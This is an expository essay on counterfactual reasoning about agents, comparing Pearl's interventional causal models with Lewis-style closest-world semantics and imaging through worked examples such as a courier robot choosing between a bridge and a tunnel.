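# Counterfactual reasoning about agents and the limits of interventional causal models

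## Counterfactuals about agents and Pearl's causal models

A counterfactual is a conditional statement about a hypothetical possibility, usually one that did not come about. *Counterfactuals* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." A counterfactual about an agent concerns what would follow if a person or machine had chosen, believed or done something different. For example, a courier robot can cross a river by either a bridge or a tunnel. This morning it took the bridge and arrived late. Would it have been late if it had taken the tunnel?

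The "if" part of such a statement, here that the courier took the tunnel, is its *antecedent*. Philosophers usually think about antecedents using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. The morning as it happened is one world. In other worlds the courier takes the tunnel, and we want to know when it arrives in those worlds. Nobody can check this by experiment, because that morning can't be repeated.

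The best-known method for answering such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His short introduction to it, *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), opens with two similar sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the first, we hold fixed the fact that someone killed Kennedy and work out who. To judge the second, we go back to before the killing, suppose that Oswald refrains, and leave open whether Kennedy dies. The same distinction applies to the courier. We know the robot was late, so if the log is wrong and it really used the tunnel, it was late by that route. But that doesn't help us determine whether it *would have been* late if it had used the tunnel.

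### Models and interventions

Pearl's method starts from a *structural causal model*. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a set of background factors, a set of variables that the model explains, an equation giving each explained variable's value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The *background factors* (also called exogenous variables) are whatever the model takes as given, and all the uncertainty is about their values. Once these values are fixed, the equations determine every other variable. A full setting of the background factors therefore picks out one possible world, and the distribution over settings is a distribution over possible worlds.

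For the courier, a small model will do:

- Traffic is heavy with probability 0.3.
- A lane in the tunnel is closed with probability 0.5, independently of the traffic.
- The courier's route follows its route setting, which has nothing to do with traffic or lanes.
- By the bridge, the courier is late exactly when traffic is heavy. By the tunnel, it is late exactly when traffic is heavy and the lane is closed.

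Traffic, lane and setting are the background factors. Route and lateness are the explained variables, with one equation each.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. So do(route = tunnel) replaces "route = setting" with "route = tunnel" and leaves the equations for traffic, lane and lateness as they were. This morning's setting was the bridge, so adding "route = tunnel" without removing "route = setting" would create a contradiction. Pearl remarks that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the modern definition in 1966, but had no operation for removing the old equation and could not get past this contradiction.

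### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. *Seeing* covers questions such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, written P(y | x). *Doing* covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, written P(y | do(x)). *Imagining* covers questions such as whether the aspirin stopped the headache, written P(y_x | x′, y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′.

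Answers at the three levels can differ greatly. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, all the resistant people survive and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant people and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people show.

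In the records, 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But if everybody were treated, 25% of the population would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. The drug therefore looks helpful at the level of seeing, although at the level of doing it is harmful on average. The third level is about whether the drug would have saved the untreated patients who died, and it would have saved about 2% of them.

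A randomised trial can estimate the 25% and the 40%, but in general not the 2%, because, as Pearl points out, nobody can go back to people who took a drug and see how they fare without it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the difference in terms of time, with questions about doing typically looking forward and counterfactual questions looking back at events that have already happened. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the simplest third-level quantity is the outcome under do(X = x) among units that actually received a different value of X. The late courier is such a unit, because it took the bridge and the question is what would have happened if it had taken the tunnel.

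### Abduction, action, prediction

To answer a third-level question, Pearl prescribes three steps. *Abduction* updates the probabilities of the background factors on everything known about the actual case. *Action* performs the intervention that the antecedent calls for. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the updated probabilities. The courier's traffic and lane can combine in four ways:

| Traffic | Tunnel lane | Probability beforehand | Late by bridge? | Late by tunnel? | Probability after a late arrival by bridge |
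|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | closed | 0.15 | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| heavy | open | 0.15 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| light | closed | 0.35 | no | no | 0 |
| light | open | 0.35 | no | no | 0 |

Taking the tunnel leads to a late arrival only in the top row, so before any evidence comes in, P(late | do(route = tunnel)) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The evidence is that the courier took the bridge and was late, which happens only in heavy traffic. Abduction therefore rules out the bottom two rows, and the top two, which started out equally probable, get 0.5 each. (Arriving late by the bridge is not evidence about the tunnel lane, so the probability of a closure doesn't change.) The action step sets the route to the tunnel. In the prediction step, the tunnel column shows the courier late in the first row and on time in the second, so the probability that the courier would have been late by the tunnel is 0.5.

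The counterfactual probability of 0.5 is more than three times the forecast of 0.15, and both are correct. The forecast applies to a random morning, while the 0.5 applies to this morning, when traffic was bad. If the courier had crossed the bridge on time, we could infer that traffic was light, and the counterfactual probability of being late by the tunnel would be zero. Averaging over the two cases gives the forecast: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15.

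All this requires the equations. If we knew only that couriers are late on 30% of bridge mornings and 15% of tunnel mornings, we couldn't tell whether a courier who was late by bridge would also have been late by tunnel. We would also need to know whether the same traffic clogs both routes. The forum exchange *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* begins with a similar puzzle, in which the probability of B given A is compatible with several different counterfactual answers. The reply there is that Pearl makes every explained variable a deterministic function of its causes and moves the uncertainty into the background factors. This requirement looks odd, but abduction depends on it.

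Engineers now build the procedure into learned simulators. For self-driving cars, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) contrasts direct prediction, which uses the history and the alternative action, with counterfactual prediction, which also uses what actually followed. The goal is to predict the outcome of the alternative action in "the same realized world, where the other agents move as they did". *WhatIf* (2026), on robots that handle objects, starts from the outcome the robot observed and adds the model's predicted difference between the replacement action and the original, so that errors common to both predictions cancel. But real drivers react to one another, so the driving paper's assumption that the other agents move as they did covers only one of the ways events could unfold if a car swerved.

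### Choice, blame and the prediction of others

When an agent is deciding what to do, the antecedent of the counterfactual is its own act. Pearl's rule for rational choice is to maximize expected utility, which for an act x is Σ P(Y_x = y) × utility(y), where Y_x is the outcome that would follow if the agent did x. A courier that cares only about punctuality should take the tunnel, because its chance of being late is 0.15 there and 0.3 on the bridge. This rule is *causal decision theory*, which some philosophers would rather call counterfactual decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia also reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne on how people think after things go wrong. People who used certain counterfactual thoughts to form plans did better in similar situations later, while those who dwelt on how much worse it could have been did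 not improve.

Pearl notes that in civil court, a defendant is the culprit if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The same test can be applied to the courier's choice of the bridge, after which the parcel arrived late. Someone who uses the forecast will say that the tunnel had an 85% chance of being on time, and will blame the choice. Someone who first takes account of the heavy traffic gets 50%, which narrowly fails the test, and will not blame it. The verdict can therefore depend on whether one predicts the result of an action (doing) or works out what would have happened that morning (imagining). Near the threshold, it can also depend on a small change in what one assumes about the alternative morning.

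To predict and understand others, we ask what an agent would have done if its situation had been different, so the act is in the consequent of the conditional rather than the antecedent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) asks this about agents built on language models, given what the agent did in the situation it actually faced. The paper applies abduction to an abstract description of the action, which someone has to choose. It then works out what that description would have been in the other situation and maps the result back to a concrete action. It does not apply abduction to the process that generates the agent's output token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), on the ground that this process does not take meaning into account.

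### The charge against the method

The objection to all this appears, in its bluntest form, in a comment under the forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*. The commenter is a co-author of *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Many possible worlds satisfy the antecedent of a counterfactual.
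2. Whether the consequent (the "then" part) holds, and with what probability, depends on how one weights those worlds.
3. There is no principled way to assign the weights.
4. Pearl's formalism makes this problem seem absent, and the problem remains.

The courier example shows how much the answer can depend on the second premise. The robot could have come to take the tunnel in several ways. Its route setting could have been different, with nothing else changed. An accident could have shut the bridge and pushed all the traffic into the tunnel, in which case a late arrival is close to certain. Or a dispatcher could have heard that the lane was open and sent the robot that way, in which case it would have been on time. Each of these is a *realisation* of the antecedent, a specific way for it to come true. A *weighting* assigns probabilities to the realisations or to the worlds that contain them.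 If all the weight is on the changed setting, the probability of a late arrival is 0.5, as before. If the weight is split evenly between the changed setting and the accident, the probability is about 0.75, and if it is all on the dispatcher, the probability is zero. Pearl's procedure puts all the weight on the changed setting, because do(route = tunnel) alters the route equation and nothing else.

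As the comment itself allows, the difficulty predates Pearl's framework and extends beyond it. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a match that nobody strikes. It seems true that it would have lit if struck, but only given oxygen, a dry match head, not too much wind and so on. The problem is to decide which actual facts to carry over into the supposition. We can't keep them all, since one of them is that the match did not light. If we keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, we are using a counterfactual to explain a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out Goodman's problem, adds two examples from W. V. Quine. One says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and the other says that he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether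 the conversation is about Caesar's brutality or his weaponry.

Working within Pearl's framework, the linguist Daniel Lassiter independently reaches the first two premises in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*. Lassiter starts from Einstein's remark that he would probably have been a musician if he had not been a physicist. "If I were a musician" would specify which intervention to make, but "If I were not a physicist" is compatible with being a barber, an electrician or unemployed, and Pearl's semantics doesn't specify how to choose among them.

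The third premise is the most open to dispute. The comment's claim that "we have no principled way" to do the weighting is weaker than the claim that no such way could exist. Pearl is impressed by how quickly people agree about sentences like the one on Oswald, and infers that they must share a structured measure of which worlds are similar to which. Their agreement is decent evidence that people have weights for ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence that they have them for the Caesar case, where the same speaker will accept either answer. Even if people share habits of weighting, those habits may not amount to a principle that justifies the weights.

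The two sides directly contradict each other on the fourth premise. Jørgensen and colleagues quote Pearl's claim that "Such difficulties do not enter the structural account", because that account relies on mechanisms rather than similarity between worlds. Pearl does accept that the three steps can be read as a way of shifting probability among worlds, known as imaging. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that "do" has two uses. It names a well-defined operation on equations, but people also use it for actions in the world, where someone still has to say which actions count. They support this with a proof that several attractive requirements on a rule for deciding which actions count jointly make the rule circular.

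The commenter also concludes that Pearl's framework probably won't be a good mathematical framework for agency, for a reason closely related to the weighting problem. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* discusses what it means to intervene on a *high-level variable*, one whose single value covers many different detailed states of the world. Its example is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of lipoprotein with opposite effects on heart disease. One can therefore "set cholesterol to 200" in many ways, with different results for the patient.

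The comment is short and gives no argument for the step from there to agency, but one is not hard to supply. Choices, beliefs and goals are clear examples of high-level variables. "The courier chose the tunnel" covers an enormous number of states of the robot's processor and memory, which may differ in what it believed about the traffic and what it would have done next.

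## How the do-operator weights possible worlds

Philosophers had a theory of which possible worlds matter to a counterfactual well before Pearl introduced the do-operator. Although their theory compares whole worlds and the do-operator edits equations, the two give the same probabilities for simple antecedents. The proof of this shows how an intervention weights possible worlds.

### Closest worlds and the Nixon problem

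Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the *closest* worlds where its antecedent holds. When we ask whether the courier would have been late if it had taken the tunnel, we ignore worlds where the river has also dried up, because they differ from the actual morning more than taking the tunnel requires.

Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world. *Conditionals and Action Logics* describes this as a function that takes a world and an antecedent and returns the world changed to make the antecedent true. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close, in which case the consequent has to hold in all of them. In the formal version in *Subjective Causality* (2024), each world has its own partial ordering of the others by closeness.

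According to Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Lewis's 1973 book used our everyday notion of overall similarity, the one we apply to faces and towns, to decide which worlds are closer than others. In 1975 Kit Fine found a problem with this. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a broken connection stops the signal looks much more like ours, with its cities still standing, than a world where the war follows. So if closeness is overall similarity, the closest button-pressing world contains no war, and the sentence is false.

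Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, kept the definition in terms of closest worlds and replaced the everyday measure with a ranking of priorities:

1. Most important is to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Next is to make the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly as large as possible.
3. Next is to avoid even small, local violations of law.
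4. Approximate similarity of particular facts counts for little or nothing.

Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic. A world where Nixon presses the button must then either differ from ours throughout its past or contain a violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle. A world that differs throughout its past loses an enormous amount of perfect match with ours. A world is closer to ours if it has the same past until a tiny miracle shortly before the button-press and follows our laws from there, and in that world war results.

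In Fine's peaceful world, a second small miracle stops the signal. The future that follows only roughly resembles ours, since Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and he still remembers pressing it. Rough resemblance has almost no weight in the ranking, so it doesn't make up for the second miracle. Wiping out every trace would restore a perfect match, but that would take a large and varied miracle, which counts most heavily against a world's closeness. The world with the war is therefore the closest.

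Lewis's ranking gives the right verdict on Nixon, but he chose it because it matches verdicts people already accept. Someone who doubts that we have any principled way of weighting worlds could fairly ask what justifies those verdicts.

Lewis also considered a simpler analysis, closer to Pearl's. We keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the antecedent, make a smooth transition, and then let the actual laws take over. Lewis thought this worked well in ordinary cases, but it doesn't apply to "If kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time. It also makes the past independent of the present by definition, so it rules out time travel without argument. Lewis wanted that independence to follow from the ranking together with what *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) describes as contingent facts about our universe and its laws.

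The smooth transition matters because a match a foot away from the striking surface can't reach it instantly, so some of the immediate past has to change for the match to be struck. Lewis conceded that this stretch of history may go in many ways, and hoped that there is no definite truth about which one it would take. His account therefore also faces the problem of multiple realisations. An intervention has no transition, because a new equation for the variable replaces the old one.

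### Moving probability from world to world

The closest-worlds definition determines whether a counterfactual is true at a given world. Lewis introduced *imaging* to get probabilities when we don't know which world is actual, and Pearl (2017) contrasts it with ordinary conditioning in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. Both operations exclude the worlds where the antecedent is false, but they redistribute the excluded probability differently. Conditioning spreads it over all the remaining worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities. Imaging moves each excluded world's probability to the remaining worlds closest to that world.

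The courier example needs a small change to bring this out, because its route had nothing to do with the traffic, and in that case conditioning and intervening agree. Suppose that the courier now gets traffic reports, and takes the tunnel on 70% of heavy mornings but only 10% of light ones. Traffic is still heavy with probability 0.3, and the bridge still makes the courier late exactly when traffic is heavy. We leave the tunnel lane out of the description, so all we know is that half of tunnel trips in heavy traffic arrive late. We then suppose that the courier takes the tunnel:

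| Traffic | Route | Late? | Probability beforehand | After conditioning on the tunnel | After imaging on the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | tunnel | yes | 0.105 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| heavy | tunnel | no | 0.105 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| light | tunnel | no | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| heavy | bridge | yes | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| light | bridge | no | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning divides the probability of each tunnel row by the rows' total, 0.28, which gives a 0.375 probability of a late arrival. This is the right answer for someone who *hears* that the courier took the tunnel, since a tunnel trip is evidence of heavy traffic.

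Imaging keeps the traffic as it was, so the 0.63 in the last row moves to the light-traffic tunnel world, and the 0.09 in the row above it splits evenly between the two heavy-traffic tunnel worlds. The probability of a late arrival is then 0.15, the same as in the original example, where the route didn't depend on the traffic. The two forecasts should match, because how the courier chooses a route doesn't affect what happens to it inside the tunnel.

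The general formula, which Pearl takes from the philosopher James Joyce, is

P(w ∖ x) = Σ_w′ P(w′) × P(w | S_x(w′)).

The left-hand side is the probability of world w after imaging on X = x. The sum runs over all worlds w′, and S_x(w′) is the set of worlds closest to w′ among those where X = x. A world where X already equals x is its own closest world, so it keeps its original probability. For the first row of the table, the formula gives 0.105 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.15.

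Conditioning is a special case. If every tunnel world were equally close to every bridge world, the formula would give the conditioned column. The two columns therefore differ only because of the choice of S_x, that is, the measure of closeness.

### Pearl's two provisions

Pearl shows that intervening is the same as imaging if one makes two assumptions about closeness, which he calls provisions:

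- **Provision 1:** worlds with the same history are equally similar to any given world.
- **Provision 2:** equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to what they had before.

To derive the result, Pearl describes a world by three groups of values (x, y, z). X is the variable the action sets, Y contains everything the action might affect, and Z contains all the other variables. We want the probability of a world w = (x\*, y, z) after supposing X = x\*.

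1. By Provision 1, the excluded worlds that send probability to w are those that share its z. Together they hold P(X ≠ x\*, z), which equals P(z) × (1 − P(x\* | z)).
2. But w has to compete for this with every other world that has the same z and has X = x\*. By Provision 2, its share is P(x\*, y, z) / P(x\*, z), or P(y | x\*, z).
3. Multiplying the two gives the amount that w receives, P(y | x\*, z) P(z) − P(x\*, y, z).
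4. Adding what w had to begin with, P(x\*, y, z), leaves P(y | x\*, z) P(z), which we can also write as P(x\*, y, z) / P(x\* | z).

This last expression is the standard formula for the probability of w under do(X = x\*). To apply it to the table, we divide the probability of each tunnel world by the probability of taking the tunnel in that traffic. This gives 0.105 / 0.7 = 0.15 for each heavy-traffic row and 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.70 for the light-traffic row.

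Provision 1 is the more important assumption. Pearl says in a footnote that "history" is a loose word here, because Z contains everything that X doesn't affect, including later events. Provision 1 therefore assumes that the courier could have taken the tunnel even if the traffic, the reports and everything else that normally leads it to choose a route had been the same. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, applies the same idea to what he calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed whatever the antecedent doesn't causally influence.

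Pearl defends this by measuring similarity in terms of mechanisms. We need to modify just one mechanism to reach a world where only the last step before the action differs from ours, but several to reach a world whose history differs at several points.

However, this count isn't enough for the argument on its own. In the original courier model, a world where the route setting was "tunnel" all along breaks no equations, whereas do(route = tunnel) breaks one. Counting modified mechanisms would favour the world with the different setting, but Provision 1 excludes that world because the setting is part of the history.

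Provision 2 determines how to split the 0.09 probability that comes from late bridge trips. If all of it went to the late tunnel world, the probability of a late arrival would be 0.195, and if none of it did, the probability would be 0.105. Pearl's rule splits it evenly because tunnel trips in heavy traffic are late half the time.

This is reasonable only if the tunnel is in the same condition on heavy mornings when the courier takes the bridge as on those when it takes the tunnel. If a dispatcher tends to send the courier through the tunnel when the lane is open, the record of tunnel trips will make the tunnel look better than it is. Pearl's derivation avoids this by putting every variable that X doesn't affect into Z, including whether the lane is open.

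Once Z includes everything, no probability is left to split between worlds. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* works with complete settings of the background factors in an acyclic model, where no variable affects itself through a loop. Each setting determines one world under the original equations and one under the altered equations. The intervention moves the setting's whole probability from the first world to the second, and Huber points out that this is imaging as Lewis defined it in 1976.

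The world that receives the excluded probability usually had a probability of zero before the intervention. For example, a world where the setting is "bridge" and the route is "tunnel" violates the original route equation. In this case, prior probabilities can't determine where the excluded probability goes, so the altered equations have to determine it.

Huber also shows how to describe an intervention as a kind of conditioning. We condition on the act together with each setting of the background factors, then average the results, weighting each by that setting's original probability.

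### Individual and pooled transfers

Pearl notices an ambiguity in the derivation. Suppose bridge trips in heavy traffic were late only half the time, so that the 0.09 in the table was split between two worlds with 0.045 each. We could divide each world's probability equally between the two heavy-traffic tunnel worlds, or add the two probabilities first and then divide the total. Either way, each tunnel world gets 0.045, because the shares depend only on the traffic.

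To tell the two processes apart, we would need to exclude one of the bridge worlds, keep the other, and see where the probability went. This would require an antecedent like "if it had not been the case that traffic was heavy, the courier took the bridge and it was late". An intervention can't express this, because it sets variables to particular values and the negation doesn't specify which of the three facts would have changed.

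The ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts, which depend only on the totals. It does affect what we conclude about a courier that took the bridge and was late. If half of that world's probability moves to each tunnel world, the chance that the courier would have been late by the tunnel is 0.5. But all of the late bridge world's probability could instead move to the late tunnel world, and all of the punctual bridge world's probability to the punctual tunnel world. The totals would be the same, but the chance would be 1. Only the full equations determine which answer is correct, as with the original courier.

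### What a fully specified model settles

We can test the charge that nobody has a principled way to assign the weights using an acyclic model with all its equations and a probability distribution over its background factors. If the antecedent sets one variable to one value, each setting of the background factors determines exactly one world, and the setting's probability is assigned to that world. This fixes the weights, so the third premise of the charge is false within the model for antecedents of this kind.

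The method also handles Fine's example more simply than Lewis's ranking does. Pearl replies in his 2013 introduction that a minimal change that gets the button pressed doesn't include disconnecting the switch. The intervention replaces the equation for the button and leaves the wiring alone, so the signal goes through and the war starts.

Determinate weights can still be wrong. A model with a false equation for the tunnel will give a definite but wrong answer. This is an ordinary error that more observations of tunnels can correct. The critic objects instead that even a correct description of the world leaves the weights open.

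### How far the two logics agree

The agreement between interventions and closest worlds extends beyond particular probabilities. Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, compared the general rules of reasoning that hold in each framework. They identified two rules that together characterise interventions in acyclic models:

- *Effectiveness*: if we set X to x, then X is x.
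- *Composition*: if setting X to x would make W equal to w, then setting W to w as well makes no further difference.

Both rules also hold for closest worlds. Galles and Pearl concluded that, for acyclic models, the causal account imposes no restrictions beyond those in Lewis's framework.

Halpern (2011) argues in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* that this gets the result backwards. Even if causal models obey all of Lewis's relevant rules, they may obey others as well, and they do. One of these is *reversibility*, which says that if setting X and W would give Y the value y, and setting X and Y would give W the value w, then setting X alone would give Y the value y.

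Halpern constructs an ordering of worlds that breaks this rule. Three variables each take the value 0 or 1, and in the actual world all three are 0. The next closest world is (1, 0, 0), followed by (1, 1, 1), with all the others further away. If the first two variables were 1, the third would be too, because the closest such world is (1, 1, 1). If the first and third were 1, the second would be too, for the same reason. But if only the first were set to 1, the other two would still be 0, because the closest such world is (1, 0, 0). Lewis's general framework allows this ordering, but no acyclic causal model can reproduce it.

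Halpern restricts the closest-worlds framework by requiring that the variables have an order in which setting a later one never changes an earlier one. Exactly the same sentences are then valid in this framework and in acyclic causal models, as long as antecedents only set variables to particular values. Acyclic causal models are therefore a special case of the closest-worlds account, with a stricter notion of closeness.

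The match can break down when a model contains loops, even if its equations always have a unique solution. Halpern gives a model with three variables in which:

- setting the first to 1 makes the second 1 and the third 0;
- setting the second to 1 makes the third 1 and the first 0;
- setting the third to 1 makes the first 1 and the second 0.

No ordering of worlds can produce this pattern. Suppose the first variable is 1 in one of the closest worlds where at least one of the variables is 1. This world must also be among the closest where the first variable is 1, so the second is 1 and the third is 0. But then it is also among the closest worlds where the second variable is 1, which requires the third to be 1. The same contradiction arises if we start with either of the other variables.

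Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms, which concerns antecedents containing "or", reasoning that their language had no such antecedents. Halpern's argument uses one ("if at least one of them were 1") in an intermediate step, although its conclusion contains none.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that calls for models of this kind and suspects they aren't good models of causality. Pressure and volume depend on each other, but an acyclic model that includes time may be able to capture any particular episode. The same approach should often work for drivers who react to one another, since each reaction comes a moment after the movement that prompted it.

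### Is similarity an afterthought?

Because Pearl bases counterfactuals on mechanisms, he regards similarity between worlds as an "afterthought" that we can read into the do-operator if we need it. The do-operator's equivalence with imaging doesn't establish that similarity is secondary, because the equivalence holds in both directions. In his 2017 paper, Pearl himself describes the result as justifying the do-operator in terms of imaging and imaging in terms of decision making.

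The natural reply is that choosing the variables and equations already decides which worlds are similar. In an example from Halpern, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the forest still burns in the closest world without the match, but if the wood is so wet that it takes both, the forest does not burn in that world. The possible worlds and the actual facts are the same in the two cases, and only the equation for the fire differs, so the equations, as Halpern says, implicitly define an ordering of the worlds.

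Pearl has the stronger argument here. The two equations make different claims about the wood, and we can test them by dropping matches in wet forests. If choosing between them is a judgement of similarity, we can check it against evidence, which we can't do when we compare worlds by how much they look alike.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) considers closest-world structures that agree with all the equations of a causal model, meaning that whenever we fix every variable except one, the remaining variable takes the value its equation gives. Many different orderings of worlds can satisfy this condition for the same model, so the equations don't fully determine which worlds are closest.

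Halpern and Pass use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A single background factor determines who throws. On Pearl's account, the bottle would still have broken if Billy had not thrown. Halpern and Pass construct an ordering of worlds that respects every equation, but in which the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either and the bottle survives.

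To exclude such orderings, they add the requirement that background factors keep their actual values in the closest worlds unless the antecedent explicitly changes them. The two frameworks then agree on every sentence whose antecedent sets variables to particular values. (The agreement can fail for an antecedent like "if X were not 0", which leaves the new value open.)

The weights come from the equations and from a rule about what to hold fixed. We can test the equations by throwing more rocks, but we can't test whether to hold the background factors fixed that way, because that rule determines which question we are asking. Lewis takes a similar view. He thinks that counterfactuals are vague, that the standard way to make them precise is to hold the past fixed, and that people depart from this standard in some conversations.

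On some accounts, the choice of background factors can matter too. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* evaluates counterfactuals by changing background factors and leaving all the equations intact. In one example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two shooters fire. The sentence "If the first shooter had fired, the captain would have signalled" is true if the court's order is the only background factor. It can become false if we add a factor that allows the first shooter to fire without a signal, even if we consider this extremely unlikely.

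Pearl's interventions avoid this sensitivity because they never change anything upstream of the antecedent. Their results still depend on which variables the modeller places upstream and which downstream. In Quine's example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War, if a model treats the available weapons as a fact about the war, unaffected by who is in command, then setting the commander to Caesar leaves the atom bomb available, and he uses it. If the model instead makes the weapons a commander thinks of depend on who the commander is, the same intervention results in Caesar using catapults.

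Both models can be acyclic and fully specified, and each assigns definite weights to the worlds where Caesar is in command. No experiment could tell us which to use, because they differ in how much of the historical Caesar they keep. Lewis holds that we may assert either sentence, but not both together. Pearl's method allows for this by giving each sentence its own model, but someone has to choose the model first. The courier's route is an easier case, because we can say quite precisely what it would mean for a robot to take the tunnel with everything upstream unchanged.

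## Antecedents that can come true in several ways

Suppose the city opens a ferry across the river, and the ferry is never late. This morning the courier still took the bridge and arrived late. Would it have been late if it had not taken the bridge? We already know that it would have been late by the tunnel with probability 0.5. If w is the probability that the courier would have used the tunnel had it not used the bridge, then the probability that it would have been late is 0.5 × w. That probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5, because the model does not specify w.

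Before the ferry opened, the same sentence was definitely true or false, because the tunnel was the only other way across. Whether an antecedent corresponds to one intervention or several depends on which values the modeller lists for the variable.

### Why an equation can't say "or" or "not"

"Route = tunnel" can replace the courier's route equation, but "route ≠ bridge" can't because it has two solutions. Pearl points out that the structural definition requires a unique solution for every variable both before and after the intervention. Antecedents joined by "and" cause no trouble, since setting two variables means replacing two equations. But "or" can even leave open which variable changes, as in "if traffic had been light or the courier had taken the ferry".

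Many ordinary instructions can be followed in several ways. Pearl's examples include exercising for at least 30 minutes a day and painting a wall either green or purple. To predict the effect of such an instruction, we have to say how often people would follow it in each way. Pearl notes that these frequencies may be unrelated to anything we observed beforehand. For example, people who exercised for more than half an hour before the rule may have typically done a full hour, while most people who follow the rule may stop at exactly 30 minutes.

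Imaging, which gives the same results as intervening for simple antecedents, doesn't have this restriction. It can divide the probability of the bridge worlds between the tunnel and the ferry in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the courier takes the tunnel three times as often as the ferry, then w is 0.75 and the probability of a late arrival is 0.375.

### The taxi driver's second choice

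Pearl tests this rule on an example in which a taxi took some diners to restaurant 1, where the food was terrible. They say they should have asked the driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. To work out how well they would have eaten, we need to know how likely they would have been to end up at each of those two.

Drivers who choose freely take 80% of their customers to restaurant 1 and 10% to each of the others. If ruling out restaurant 1 leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, each has a probability of 0.5. But the same overall figures could come from a mixture of two types of driver:

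| Type of driver | Share of drivers | To restaurant 1 | To restaurant 2 | To restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On restaurant 3's payroll | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not on the payroll | 0.9 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| All drivers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Drivers on the payroll would go to restaurant 3 whether or not the customers ruled out restaurant 1. The others would all go to restaurant 2, the only alternative they use. The probability of going to restaurant 2 is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, although the overall frequencies haven't changed. If restaurant 2 serves good food 80% of the time and restaurant 3 only 20%, the chance of a good meal is 0.5 on the first calculation and 0.74 on the second.

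The two calculations can even differ on which restaurant is more likely. If 20% of drivers are on the payroll, restaurant 3 gets more customers overall than restaurant 2, so preserving the overall ratio gives restaurant 2 a probability of 0.31. Working out what each type of driver would do gives restaurant 2 a probability of 0.8. Both calculations use imaging, and they differ only in whether the model includes the type of driver.

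Pearl's figures are for a driver picked at random, but the diners are talking about the driver they had, who took them to restaurant 1 and so can't be on restaurant 3's payroll. If we apply abduction first, as Pearl's method for counterfactuals requires, this driver would certainly have gone to restaurant 2. If the diners instead say they should have asked for restaurant 2 by name, it makes no difference which driver they had, because every driver would have taken them there.

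Pearl presents the disagreement over this example as a dialogue. An imaging analyst thinks a driver who prefers restaurant 2 to restaurant 3 is unlikely to reverse that preference just because restaurant 1 is no longer an option, and concludes that preserving the ratio is a sensible default. A structural analyst replies that data about three options doesn't determine what drivers will do with two. Even if every driver preserves their own ratio, the population may not, as the payroll example shows.

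The imaging analyst accepts the example but concludes from it that imaging is about what a person should believe. Someone who believes the payroll exists should answer 0.9, and someone who has no reason to suspect it can't do better than 0.5. The structural theory also includes other quantities that depend on unknown mechanisms, such as the probability that an outcome would have been different without its supposed cause. This probability is well defined in the theory, though an incomplete model may not be enough to calculate it. The analyst can therefore ask why "restaurant 2 or 3" should be undefined even in a complete model.

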